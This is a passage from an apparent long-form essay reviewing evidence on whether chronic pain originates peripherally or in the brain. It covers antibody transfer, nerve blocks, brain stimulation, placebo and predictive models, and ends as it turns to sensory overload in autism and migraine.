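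It is also unclear whether binding to the glia matters. In earlier studies of Canadian and Swedish patients, people whose antibodies bound more strongly to these cells tended to have worse pain. Berwick and colleagues then found that IgG from 18 people with long COVID, whose symptoms included severe pain and fatigue, did not make mice hypersensitive, although samples from the worst affected bound strongly to the glia. Samples from people who had fully recovered from COVID-19 bound just as strongly. Binding to glia is therefore not enough to cause pain, and nobody has identified the molecule that the harmful antibodies attack.

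The match between mice and patients is imperfect too. Israel and colleagues found that IgG from people with fibromyalgia made mice sensitive to light touch and made some of the mice's A-beta touch fibres respond to cold. More of these fibres than usual also responded to cold in the patients. But the patients' fibres responded less than usual to pressure, the opposite of what happened in the mice.

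### Lowering patients' antibodies

If antibodies keep the pain going, removing them should relieve it. Israel and colleagues mention three patients who had plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. All three reported that pain affected them less a month later, but there was no comparison group.

UCB's *Clinical Study Results* (2025) describes a placebo-controlled trial of rozanolixizumab, a drug that makes the body break down IgG faster, in 63 people with severe fibromyalgia in the United Kingdom. After 12 weeks of weekly infusions, the average score for how much pain interfered with daily life was 5.76 out of 10 in the 22 people on the drug and 6.30 in the 41 on placebo. UCB concluded that the drug had not meaningfully helped, and as of July 2025 it had no plans for further fibromyalgia trials. People on the drug also had more side effects, which may have let some of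 them guess what they were taking, but that would be more likely to exaggerate a benefit than to hide one.

Twelve weeks may have been too short. Mountford, Adler and colleagues (2024) had warned in *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*, the proceedings of a workshop whose participants included Goebel, that improvement can lag behind the fall in antibodies and that six months would be more informative. They published this before the trial ended, so they were not making excuses for a disappointing result. The Stanford mice recovered within two weeks of their first injection, but a person who has been in pain for years might recover more slowly, particularly if the drug lowers the harmful antibodies without eliminating them. UCB also chose patients by diagnosis and severity, not by whether their antibodies had any effect on mice, so patients whose pain had another cause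 may have diluted the result.

The trial counts against the suggestion by Goebel, who has received consultancy fees from UCB, that antibodies sustain most severe fibromyalgia. It was too small and too short to rule out that they do so in some patients. In *Immunoadsorption Versus Sham Treatment for Post-COVID Syndrome*, a trial in 40 people, filtering antibodies from the blood also worked no better than a sham procedure. This adds little about fibromyalgia, because antibodies from people with long COVID had not made the Stanford mice hypersensitive.

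### Complex regional pain syndrome

Goebel's group had first tried antibody transfer with CRPS. Mice that received patients' IgG moved abnormally but were no more sensitive to pain. In 2011, the researchers also made a small cut in one hind paw, which would not normally cause lasting sensitivity. IgG from every patient they tested made the injured paw swell and stay painful when pressed, while the rest of the body was unaffected. In people with CRPS, the pain also usually follows an injury and is largely confined to one limb.

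The antibodies made C fibres more excitable and activated glia along the pain pathways in the spinal cord and brain. *Mechanisms of complex regional pain syndrome* reports that blocking interleukin-1, an inflammatory signalling molecule, both prevented and reversed the changes, so the central changes in these mice did not sustain themselves without that signal. Mice with fibromyalgia antibodies showed no such activation of glia in the spinal cord or brain, although researchers attribute fibromyalgia to the central nervous system more often than they do complex regional pain syndrome.

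Treatment trials in people have been less encouraging. Intravenous immunoglobulin, a mixture of antibodies from many blood donors, can dampen harmful immune responses. In *Intravenous immunoglobulin treatment of the complex regional pain syndrome* (2010), 12 patients completed a double-blind trial in which each received immunoglobulin and saline at different times. Their average pain score, out of 10, was 1.55 points lower after immunoglobulin than after saline (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.82).

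*Low-Dose Intravenous Immunoglobulin Treatment for Long-Standing Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* (Goebel, Bisla and colleagues, 2017) reports a later trial with 111 patients at seven British centres. Over six weeks, pain averaged 7.2 on immunoglobulin and 6.9 on placebo. After adjustment, pain was 0.27 points higher on immunoglobulin, with a confidence interval from 0.25 lower to 0.80 higher. This interval is far from overlapping the earlier trial's, so imprecision alone does not explain the disagreement. The patients in the larger trial had generally been ill for longer, which might have made a difference. But the small trial's researchers had warned that chance or recruitment could have affected their result, and the larger trial deserves more weight.

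Neither result settles whether antibodies cause CRPS. The larger trial used a low dose and did not test treatment early in the illness. *Autoimmune regulation of chronic pain* points out that immunoglobulin acts on the immune system in several ways, so even a clear success would not have shown that the treatment worked by neutralising harmful antibodies.

### Back pain and joint replacement

Antibodies may contribute to some back pain as well. At the workshop that Mountford and colleagues describe, Wade Kingery reported that puncturing a spinal disc made ordinary mice hypersensitive for 24 weeks but had little or no such effect on mice that could not make antibodies. When the researchers injected antibodies from people with chronic back pain into the spinal fluid of these mice, the mice became more sensitive. The injected antibodies may have acted on the spinal cord, so this experiment is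 weaker evidence for a peripheral cause than the fibromyalgia experiment. Brain scans can also help predict whose back pain will last, although what they detect may not be what makes the pain last.

Joint replacement is closer to an experiment on people. A surgeon replaces the worn surfaces of a painful joint with metal and plastic. If the joint was causing the pain, the pain should stop, as with a nerve block, but only after the wound has healed.

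Most patients improve greatly, but a substantial minority do not. *Chronic Pain and Stiffness After Total Knee Arthroplasty* reports lasting pain in about a fifth of patients three months after a knee replacement and in 12% to 15% after two years. *Beyond Synovitis* reports an estimate of at least 14% six to twelve months after a hip replacement. It also describes an American study that recorded whether 6,631 people had high-impact chronic pain before and after a knee, hip or shoulder replacement. The figures below are based on that study's results.

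| | High-impact pain after surgery | No high-impact pain after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact pain before surgery | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| No high-impact pain before surgery | 4.8% | 49.9% |

About two-thirds of the people who had high-impact pain before surgery no longer had it afterwards (30.1 ÷ 45.3 ≈ 0.66). Some may still have had milder pain, and some might have improved without an operation, since people tend to have surgery when their pain is at its worst. Still, the result fits the view that the joint was causing much of the pain, even though many had been in pain for years.

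Pain that continues after surgery is limited evidence for a central source, because surgeons leave most of the surrounding muscle, ligament and skin in place and may injure nerves. Between a third and a half of people with lasting pain after a knee replacement have features of neuropathic pain. The operation may also have caused pain in the 4.8% who developed high-impact pain afterwards. But patients with widespread pain and other features of fibromyalgia tend to have worse pain after surgery, as expected if their nervous systems amplify any remaining input.

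Some of the brain changes associated with chronic pain are reversible. In *Brain Gray Matter Decrease in Chronic Pain Is the Consequence and Not the Cause of Pain* (2009), Rodriguez-Raecke and colleagues found that people with painful hip arthritis had less grey matter than healthy people in several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex. They rescanned ten of the patients after a hip replacement had ended their pain, and by four months some of these regions had gained grey matter. Being more active could have contributed. *Beyond Synovitis* adds that scores on a questionnaire for central sensitisation may also fall after joint replacement, though reduced distress could lower them too. An abnormal brain scan in someone with chronic pain is therefore not good evidence that the pain has become independent of the body.

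### The dispute over nociplastic pain

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner hold that there is no pain without nociception. Their view is compatible with the category of nociplastic pain, to which doctors usually assign fibromyalgia, because the category covers pain from nociception that is altered but still present.

A more serious problem is that the category depends on what doctors can detect. A woman with fibromyalgia and normal scans is classified as having nociplastic pain. If a skin biopsy then reveals small-fibre disease that could explain her pain, it is reclassified as neuropathic, although her condition is the same. Sceptics are right that failing to find a peripheral source does not show that there isn't one, particularly when routine examinations do not include recordings from C fibres.

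The sceptics' claim becomes harder to refute as the definition of nociception widens. After an avulsion, overactive dorsal horn neurons can cause pain in the arm without a noxious stimulus. This is pain without nociception if "nociception" means processing a noxious stimulus, but not if it means any activity in the pain pathways. The two sides can therefore disagree about the definition even when they agree about which neurons are firing.

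Defenders of the category value it mainly for its clinical use. *Chronic primary musculoskeletal pain*, which Clauw helped to write, argues that the diagnosis can reassure patients, spare them unnecessary tests and direct treatment towards the central nervous system, but accepts that the category needs further validation. Martins-Alves and Almeida defend a more cautious version, in which "nociplastic" describes a clinical picture and does not specify how much the periphery contributes in each patient. This version is compatible with the antibody findings. Advising doctors to move away from peripheral treatments is harder to justify, because some of these patients may have overactive nociceptors.

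### Why the pain would still depend on the brain

If a longer trial showed that clearing the antibodies from people's blood cured their fibromyalgia, the sensory ganglia would be the probable source of a pain that many researchers had placed in the brain. But the pain would depend on the brain as much as before. A cataract blurs a person's vision by clouding the lens of the eye, yet the person still needs a working brain to see anything at all. In the same way, an antibody could make nociceptors fire too readily, and the pain could still depend entirely on what those impulses did when they reached the brain.

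The brain-centred account would therefore still be consistent with the discovery, which would give Aranyosi's peripheral mind hypothesis only a little support. Abnormal firing would avoid the problem that ordinary impulses pose for his view in post-stroke pain, but it would not show that the overactive fibres were part of the pain as well as a cause of it.

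## Intervening on the brain and recording from it

If nerve impulses cause pain only through their effect on the brain, anything else with the same effect should hurt just as much. Surgeons can test this in people who need brain surgery for other reasons, by exciting a small patch of brain with an electrode while nothing unusual is happening to the rest of the body.

### Stimulating the cortex and thalamus

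Before operating on someone with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes insert electrodes deep into the brain to find where the seizures start. Doctors then pass weak currents through the electrodes and ask what the patient feels. In *Stimulation of the human cortex and the experience of pain*, Mazzola, Isnard and colleagues (2012) analysed 4,160 of these stimulations across every lobe of the brain in 164 patients. About 60 (1.4%) were painful. All the painful sites were in the posterior insula or the neighbouring second somatosensory area, part of the fold of cortex that covers the insula.

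So activity that starts in the cortex can produce pain without a noxious stimulus. Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who mapped the cortex by stimulating its surface during operations, rarely caused pain, partly because his electrodes could seldom reach these buried areas.

But 60 out of 4,160 is still very few. Stimulation commonly produces flashes of light in the visual cortex and tingling in the primary somatosensory cortex, but no part of the cortex seems to produce pain as dependably. In *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula*, Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016) cite earlier work in which stimulating the insula mostly caused tingling or warmth, and pain seemed to occur mainly where the tissue was prone to seizures. Healthy cortex may therefore be even less likely to produce pain than Mazzola's figures suggest.

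Electrical stimulation may also be too crude to produce pain reliably. An electrode excites thousands of neurons at once rather than in their normal order. If pain requires a particular pattern of activity across several regions, as Melzack and Hardcastle think, stimulating one point would rarely produce it.

Stimulating the thalamus can also cause pain. In *The sensation of angina can be evoked by stimulation of the human thalamus* (1994), Lenz, Gracely and colleagues describe a patient with a history of angina, the chest pain that occurs when the heart gets too little blood. During brain surgery, a current in the sensory thalamus caused pain that the patient called almost identical to angina, except that it started and stopped with the current. Tests found no sign that the heart was under strain. Thalamic stimulation seems to cause pain more often in people who have had chronic pain than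 in people having surgery for a tremor. Past pain may have changed these circuits so that stimulating them causes pain.

### Painful seizures

Aranyosi replied to stimulation experiments that the device stands in for a nerve. A seizure is harder for him to explain because it involves no device. *Paroxysmal pain as the only presentation of focal epilepsy* describes a man with a brain tumour who came to hospital with sudden, excruciating pain in his right arm and face, which was the only symptom of a seizure.

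Some painful seizures start in the area where stimulation causes pain. *Painful Todd's* describes a patient whose seizures began in the right insula and left one side of the body weak and painful for some time afterwards. Stimulating the insula reproduced the pain and some of the weakness. Isnard, Magnin and colleagues (2011), in *Does the insula tell our brain that we are in pain?*, recorded another patient's painful seizures starting in the posterior insula. The seizures stopped after doctors used heat to destroy the small area where they began. Together, the recording, stimulation and treatment are good evidence that this activity caused the pain.

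However, nobody seems to have silenced or recorded from the peripheral nerves in any of these cases. The patients' nerves were still sending their ordinary background signals. Muscle contractions during a seizure can also excite nociceptors, though that would not explain a seizure whose only symptom is pain. Descending fibres could have carried activity from the cortex to the dorsal horn, which might then have sent signals back up. Pain without any peripheral activity would refute Aranyosi's hypothesis, but none of these cases is therefore an example of it.

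The cases still count against the hypothesis, for much the same reason as post-stroke pain does. The man with the tumour had no known injury to his arm, so nothing obvious would have made its nociceptors start firing when the seizure began and stop when it ended. A defender of the hypothesis would have to say that the arm's unchanged background signals became part of a pain for a few minutes and then stopped being part of it.

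A stricter test would combine stimulation with a nerve block. After finding a site in the insula where a current made the hand hurt, doctors could numb the arm with a brachial plexus block and stimulate the site again. If the hand still hurt, the pain would not depend on signals from that arm, although nerves elsewhere in the body would still be active.

### Whether pain occurs in the brainstem

Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, suggest that people experience pain in a part of the brain deeper than the cortex, perhaps the brainstem. Marshall Devor, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had worked with Vaso on the ganglion injections for phantom limb pain. Baron and Devor point out that stimulating the cortex hardly ever causes pain, that epileptic seizures seldom begin with pain, and that damage to the cortex does not have the effects one would expect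 if pain occurred there. In their view, the cortex evolved to supply detailed information to a much older system that was already conscious.

This argument depends on painful seizures being rare, but how rare they are is uncertain. Published estimates of how often seizures hurt range from 0.2% to 23.6%, according to *A rare but treatable cause of recurrent chest pain*. Pain seldom occurs without other seizure symptoms, so patients and doctors may overlook it.

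Evidence from brain damage gives the proposal more support. Liberati and colleagues cite a study that found no measurable change in the pain thresholds of 24 people whose strokes had damaged the insula. This is surprising if the insula is where pain occurs. But several cortical areas might be able to serve the same function, so losing one might not abolish pain even if pain depends on the cortex.

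Direct evidence about the brainstem's role in conscious pain is hard to interpret. Stimulating parts of the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can make an awake patient feel pain and fear. But pain fibres from the spinal cord pass through the midbrain on their way to the thalamus, so the current may only be exciting these fibres.

Baron and Devor's proposal is a brain-centred account, since the brainstem is part of the brain. It is also consistent with Mazzola's 60 painful stimulations, because a current in the insula could cause pain by exciting the brainstem. Recording from the brainstem during painful stimulation of the insula could help show whether this happens.

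### Pain that does not distress

Brain damage can also separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. In pain asymbolia, a person recognises that something is painful but does not seem to mind. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body, but who did not recognise the unpleasantness of painful stimuli and self-injured. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports only about 30 published cases since then. Many of these patients had damage around the second somatosensory area and the adjacent insula, usually on the language-dominant side of the brain.

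In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients. All six could identify a stimulus as painful, but their emotional reactions and attempts to protect themselves were much weaker than normal. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had suggested that the damage disconnects the second somatosensory area from the limbic system, including the amygdala, which is important for fear. Sensory processing could then continue without the usual emotional reaction.

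These cases need some caution because damage to the language-dominant side of the brain can make it hard for patients to understand questions or describe their feelings. Schilder and Stengel's patient had trouble understanding speech. But a language problem would not explain why a patient fails to pull away from something painful.

Surgeons can deliberately produce a milder version of the condition. In cingulotomy, they destroy a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides, usually in people with severe pain that nothing else has relieved. Some patients afterwards say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Most of the evidence comes from studies without a control group. The operation can also reduce attention and initiative, so some patients may complain less because they are less active in general.

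The IASP defines pain as an unpleasant experience, so a sensation that someone doesn't mind is strictly not pain, although the patients themselves often say it is. Either way, the distress is gone, and distress is the main reason chronic pain matters. A brain lesion can remove this distress even though the peripheral nerves are intact. Activity in nociceptors is therefore not enough for suffering, and neither is whatever brain activity allows these patients to recognise a stimulus as painful.

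### Looking for a response specific to pain

When people in a scanner feel pain, activity usually rises in the thalamus, the primary and secondary somatosensory areas, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers came to call these regions the "pain matrix", and some treated activity there as a sign that a person was in pain. That inference works only if the activity does not occur without pain.

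Liberati and colleagues tested it in six people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the insula. They delivered painful pulses of heat to the hand, harmless vibrations to a fingertip, loud tones and bright flashes, leaving five to ten seconds between stimuli so each one would stand out. The patients rated all four as equally intense, although only the heat hurt.

Each kind of stimulus produced a large wave with two peaks at the same places in the insula. The first peak came about 184 milliseconds after the heat and 113 milliseconds after the vibration, which fits the slower speed of A-delta fibres. The researchers then statistically separated the recordings into components from different sources. Components common to all four kinds of stimulus accounted for 88% of the first peak after painful heat and 95% of the second. No component was specific to the painful heat.

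So most of this response probably reflects something that a burn, a loud tone and a bright flash have in common, such as suddenly drawing attention. The insula could still contain neurons specific to pain, because each electrode sums the activity of many cells and could miss a small group. In later work, Liberati's group found higher-frequency activity in the insula that was stronger for painful heat than for the other stimuli.

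Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, scanned two people who had never felt pain because of an inherited mutation. Both felt a normally painful mechanical stimulus without pain, but it activated the pain matrix in much the same pattern as in four healthy people. The sample is small, but even one clear case shows that this broad pattern of activity is not sufficient for pain.

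Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, trained a computer program to recognise the detailed pattern of brain activity that accompanies painful heat. The program distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, and from the anticipation or memory of pain, in more than 90% of comparisons. This is much better than checking whether the insula is active. But painful heat excites nociceptors as well as the brain, so the program's success does not show that the brain pattern alone would be enough for pain.

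### Brain activity that predicts lasting pain

Scanning studies cited in *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* found that brain activity during chronic pain differs from the response to a burn. In 2006, for example, Marwan Baliki and colleagues found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, varied with the intensity of patients' chronic back pain, while activity in the insula varied with the pain of heat applied to the skin.

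In *Corticostriatal functional connectivity predicts transition to chronic back pain* (2012), Baliki's group then tested whether brain scans could predict whose pain would last. They followed 39 people for a year, all of whom had had back pain for one to four months. The pain persisted in about half of them. In these people's first scans, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was more closely synchronised with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in motivation and learning, than in the others.

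Baliki and colleagues inferred that this circuit helps to cause chronic pain. They may be right, since the difference came before the outcome. But all the participants were already in pain at the first scan, so the difference could also have been an effect of an injury that was going to heal slowly. Even if the circuit is a cause, it might work by amplifying signals that continue to arrive from the back, and the finding doesn't show whether such signals were still arriving.

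Chowdhury, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Individual Pain Sensitivity Using a Novel Cortical Biomarker Signature*, avoided the first problem by starting with healthy people. They injected nerve growth factor into a jaw muscle, which makes the jaw sore for days. To predict who would be in more pain, they measured the speed of the brain's alpha rhythm (an oscillation of about ten cycles per second) and how readily a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made a muscle respond. Because everyone received the same injection, the result suggests that differences in the brain affect how much a given injury hurts. In the toy model used earlier for nerve blocks, these would be differences in gain (*g*). But people's muscles may also have reacted differently to the injection.

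### Electrodes that track and treat chronic pain

Implanted electrodes can record from someone's brain for months, compared with about an hour in a scanner. Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, implanted electrodes in four people with chronic pain, three with pain after a stroke and one with phantom limb pain. The electrodes recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. The participants rated their pain several times a day, and the researchers could predict each person's ratings from the recordings, mainly those from the orbitofrontal cortex.

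The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Research funded by the BRAIN and HEAL Initiatives sheds light*, a summary of the 2023 study, calls chronic neuropathic pain "a brain disorder". The recordings do not establish this, because brain activity would rise and fall with the pain even if signals from a limb were driving the pain. Nerve blocks have relieved phantom limb pain and pain after a stroke in other patients, but nobody blocked the nerves of the four patients in this study.

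Later recordings cover more of the brain. Saal, Khambhati and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, trained programs to distinguish high from low pain in six people with electrodes in dozens of regions. Given one recording from each state, a typical program would pick out the high-pain one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The programs did better than chance for five of the six people, but the most useful signals differed greatly between people.

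Liu, Quigg and colleagues (2026), in *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain*, recorded from the insula in another six people for five minutes each morning over four to seven days. On days when a person's pain was more intense, the alpha rhythm tended to be stronger in the posterior insula on the side opposite the pain. This relationship accounted for about 33% of the day-to-day variation within each person. A faster rhythm, beta, was more closely related to how unpleasant the pain was, and accounted for about 19%. Given Liberati and colleagues' findings, the signals from the insula might partly reflect attention or alertness, which also vary with pain. Liu and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and 34 days of recordings are few for so many comparisons.

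Doctors have also used electrodes to treat pain, with mixed results. *Electromagnetic neuromodulation for chronic pain* reports on two early trials run by the device manufacturer Medtronic, with 196 and 50 patients. Neither trial met the goal of 50% pain relief in at least half of the implanted patients after a year. Some patients in other studies improved at first and then lost the benefit.

Shirvalkar's group thought the best place to stimulate might differ between patients. In *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, six people with neuropathic pain spent ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes in many brain regions. The researchers tested each person's sites in turn, comparing real with sham stimulation. The five people who had worthwhile relief received permanent implants that adjusted the stimulation in response to recorded signs of pain. Personalised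 stimulation worked better than sham in a double-blind comparison, and some of the benefit lasted up to three and a half years.

This approach assumes that a brain region will give similar signals months later through a different electrode. Leriche, Wozny and colleagues (2026), in *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation*, checked 17 regions in the five people with permanent implants. In every region, the strongest rhythm was within one cycle per second of its original frequency.

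The treatment remains experimental. Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* reports that two participants had serious complications from surgery, though none from the stimulation. Sanders (2026), in *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain*, describes three patients who had lasting relief after a week of brain mapping, but three patients are too few to show how often this would happen.

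Dongyang, Cunha and Lapa (2025), in *Insula Deep Brain Stimulation for Neuropathic Pain*, stimulated the same part of the insula in all ten participants in a double-blind trial. Magnetic stimulation of that area had already improved the participants' pain. They estimated an 82.3% probability that more people would respond to real stimulation than to sham, with a 95% credible interval of 10% to 130% for the difference in response rates. These figures are inconsistent, because an interval entirely above zero implies a probability of benefit of at least 97.5%. A difference in response rates also cannot exceed 100%. The trial suggests a benefit but doesn't establish its size.

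Even a large and reliable benefit would not show that a pain starts in the brain. In the toy model, halving the gain (*g*) with an electrode has the same effect as halving the input (*I*) with a drug. Blocking a nerve in someone who already has recording electrodes would be more informative. If the pain and the brain signal that tracks it both disappeared, that would show that the signal depends on the nerve. If only the pain disappeared, that would show that the signal is not sufficient for the pain.

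### Expectation, placebo and hypnosis

The brain can also change pain without an electrode. Klein (2023), in *Transduction, Calibration, and the Penetrability of Pain*, retells a case from 1995 in which a builder jumped onto a 15-centimetre nail that went through his boot. The slightest movement of the nail hurt so much that doctors sedated him before pulling it out. When they removed the boot, they found that the nail had passed between his toes without injuring him.

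Klein thinks the sight of the nail made the builder believe he had a terrible injury, and that this belief produced the pain. That is probably right, but a nail wedged between two toes presses on the skin whenever it moves, and the builder felt pain when it moved. The case is therefore not an example of pain without peripheral activity. His belief may have turned harmless pressure into agony.

Expectation can reduce pain as well. An inert pill often relieves pain if patients believe it is a painkiller, and Klein notes that hypnosis has helped people through childbirth and the cleaning of burns. In 1978, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields found that naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids, can reduce the relief that a placebo gives. The opioids act partly through the periaqueductal grey and a lower part of the brainstem, the rostral ventromedial medulla. This lower part contains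 "on" cells that strengthen pain signals in the spinal cord and "off" cells that weaken them. Scans have shown that a placebo can reduce the spinal cord's response to pain.

For this reason, Klein argues that beliefs mostly affect pain by adjusting the equipment that detects it. Klein counts the dorsal horn as part of that equipment, along with the nociceptors, because it combines many kinds of input before sending a signal to the brain. Its local connecting neurons outnumber the neurons that project upwards by about 30 to 1. On this view, a placebo is more like turning down a microphone than ignoring the loudspeaker. This could explain why beliefs have such uneven effects. Knowing for certain that a hand is gone doesn't stop an amputee from feeling pain in it, and neither does strongly wishing to be free of pain.

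The microphone comparison probably does not apply to most placebo relief. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) combined data from 603 people in 20 brain-scanning studies. Placebos reduced reported pain moderately but hardly changed the brain pattern that Wager's program had learned to associate with painful heat. If placebos worked mainly by weakening signals in the spinal cord, this pattern should have weakened substantially too. Much of the relief probably comes from other brain processes, and some may come from people reporting less pain than they feel. Klein accepts that changes in the spinal cord do not explain every effect of belief.

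Hypnosis can change how unpleasant a pain is while leaving its intensity much the same. Rainville, Duncan and colleagues (1997), in *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex*, had hypnotised volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water. Suggestions that the water was either more or less unpleasant changed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the primary somatosensory cortex. This agrees with the reports of people who have had a cingulotomy, although hypnosis leaves the brain intact.

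Rainville and colleagues did not record from nociceptors, but researchers could apply the second half of Craver's test by combining hypnosis with microneurography. If hypnosis changed only the unpleasantness and the nociceptors fired as before, the nociceptors would fail the test as constituents of the unpleasantness, though they might still be constituents of the sensation.

### A predictive model of pain

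Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia: A Predictive Coding Perspective*, offer a more exact account of how expectation works. They propose that the nervous system combines the pain it predicts with the signals it receives, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In its simplest form, the model is a weighted average:

pain = (*w*ₑ × *E* + *w*ᵢ × *I*) ÷ (*w*ₑ + *w*ᵢ)

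Here *E* is the expected pain and *I* is the pain that the incoming signals indicate, both on a scale of 0 to 10. The weights, *w*ₑ and *w*ᵢ, represent precision, which is one divided by the variance. A signal that varies little from moment to moment has high precision, so it has more influence.

Suppose someone expects pain of 6 with a weight of 1, and the incoming signals indicate 2 with a weight of 3:

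pain = (1 × 6 + 3 × 2) ÷ (1 + 3) = 12 ÷ 4 = 3

The person feels more pain than the signals alone would indicate, but much less than they expected. If a convincing placebo lowers the expectation to 2, the pain falls to 2. The builder's pain fits this account if he expected severe pain and was very certain of it. If his expectation of 9 had a weight of 4 and the input of 1 had a weight of 1, his pain would be (9 × 4 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5, or 7.4.

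The model correctly predicted at least one result that a simpler theory might have gotten wrong. In *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia* (2018), Grahl, Onat and Büchel gave two groups of people a sham treatment and secretly lowered the heat so that the treatment seemed to work. Both groups had the same average relief, but the relief varied more in one group. The group with more consistent relief later showed a larger placebo effect. The model predicts this because consistent experience makes an expectation more precise.

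A nerve block is a harder case because the formula does not specify what happens when the signals stop. Their absence might count as missing information, in which case the weight on the input falls to zero and only the expectation remains. Or it might count as good evidence that nothing is wrong, in which case the input is 0 but keeps its weight of 3. The table shows the pain in each case.

| | Expected pain (weight) | Input (weight) | Pain |
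|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve working | 6 (1) | 2 (3) | 3 |
| Nerve blocked, silence ignored | 6 (1) | none (0) | 6 |
| Nerve blocked, silence counts as good evidence | 6 (1) | 0 (3) | 1.5 |

The two versions also differ in how the pain changes over time, if the pain at each moment becomes the expectation for the next. If silence is ignored, the pain stays at 6 for as long as the block lasts. If silence is good evidence, the pain falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, from 1.5 to about 0.4 and then to about 0.1.

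The same model can therefore predict that a nerve block will double the pain or almost abolish it, depending on how it treats silence from the nerve. The near-complete relief that Haroutounian and colleagues reported fits the version that treats silence as good evidence. Pain in an arm whose nerve roots have torn away, or phantom pain that returns under spinal anaesthesia, fits the version that ignores silence. Choosing the version after seeing the result can explain any of these outcomes but does not predict them, so a nerve block can test the model only if the theorist chooses the version beforehand.

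In one reasonable version of the model, a nerve's silence counts as evidence only when the nerve otherwise seems to be working, just as a quiet smoke alarm is reassuring only if its power light is on. A drug that silenced the pain fibres but spared touch should then relieve pain better than a full block that numbed the whole limb. This version can explain why a brachial plexus block often leaves people with a phantom arm in a fixed position, since the last known posture would persist once the signals stopped. It has more trouble explaining why the pain of Haroutounian's patients disappeared even though the block had numbed the whole painful area.

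## Sensory overload

Sensory overload differs from the chronic pains described so far because there is an obvious stimulus, and it does other people no harm. One shopper may have to leave a bright, noisy supermarket while another hardly notices the lights. The cause of that difference could lie in the sense organs, the nerves, the spinal cord or the brain.

### What people report

Sensory differences are so common in autism that the American diagnostic manual lists them as a core feature. Tasnim, Alkislar and colleagues (2024), in *The developmental timing of spinal touch processing alterations predicts behavioral changes*, cite figures showing that more than 94% of autistic people have some sensory difficulty and 60% have difficulty with touch. Zeliadt (2019), in *Drugs that calm ‘touch neurons’ may ease autism traits*, writes that about 70% have unusual sensory responses. Such figures depend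 on the questionnaire used, and because parents often fill it in, the figures partly measure what parents noticed.

Schaffler, Middleton and Abdus-Saboor (2019), in *Mechanisms of Tactile Sensory Phenotypes in Autism*, note that some autistic people hate hugs but seek out firm pressure. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, described having both reactions in a 1986 memoir and built a machine to squeeze her body between padded boards. A general oversensitivity to touch would not explain this combination. Schaffler and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike the social side of a hug more than its pressure.

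People with migraine are more sensitive to light during attacks than between them. *Retinal connections to migraine* reports that during an attack, most colours of light worsened the headache in about 80% of patients, whereas between attacks light triggered a headache in only 16% to 19%. *Visual Perception in Migraine* reports that even between attacks, people with migraine are more averse to light than others and more easily bothered by striped patterns.

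Many people with fibromyalgia find everyday light, noise, smells and pressure on the skin hard to bear. In hyperacusis, an intolerance of ordinary sound, the clatter of plates may seem far too loud or frightening, or may cause pain in the ear. Researchers call the painful form noxacusis.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

"Sensitive to noise" can mean that a person detects fainter sounds than other people do, that their nervous system responds more strongly to the same sound, or that they find the same response more distressing. Two formulas show how easily a questionnaire could confuse these:

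response = gain × (stimulus − threshold)

distress = reactivity × response

The table applies them to four imaginary people who hear a sound with a strength of 10.

| Person | Threshold | Gain | Reactivity | Response | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Low threshold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| High gain | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| High reactivity | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

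The last three would give the same answer when asked how much the sound bothers them. A hearing test would identify only the person with the low threshold. A recording of the response would identify that person and the one with high gain. The person with high reactivity would look normal on both.

Responses to a repeated, harmless stimulus usually shrink, which is called habituation. Two people might respond equally to the first sound, but one person's response might fall by 20% with each repetition and the other's by 5%. By the tenth sound, their responses would be 13% (0.8⁹) and 63% (0.95⁹) of their original size. A short test might therefore miss a difference that is obvious after an hour in an open-plan office.

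*Diminished Signal‐to‐Noise Ratio Disrupts Somatosensory Population Encoding and Drives Tactile Hyposensitivity* reviews tests in which autistic people were worse than others at detecting faint, slow vibrations on the fingers, about as good at detecting faster ones, and better at detecting faint vibrations on the forearm. These results do not suggest that autistic people are simply more sensitive to touch. The paper itself studies mice with a mutation in *Fmr1*, the gene behind fragile X syndrome, a common inherited cause of autism. These mice were less sensitive to touch than normal mice, but in other experiments the same mutation made mice avoid having their whiskers stroked. Poor detection of touch and strong avoidance of it can therefore occur in the same kind of animal.

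### Altering genes in the touch neurons of mice

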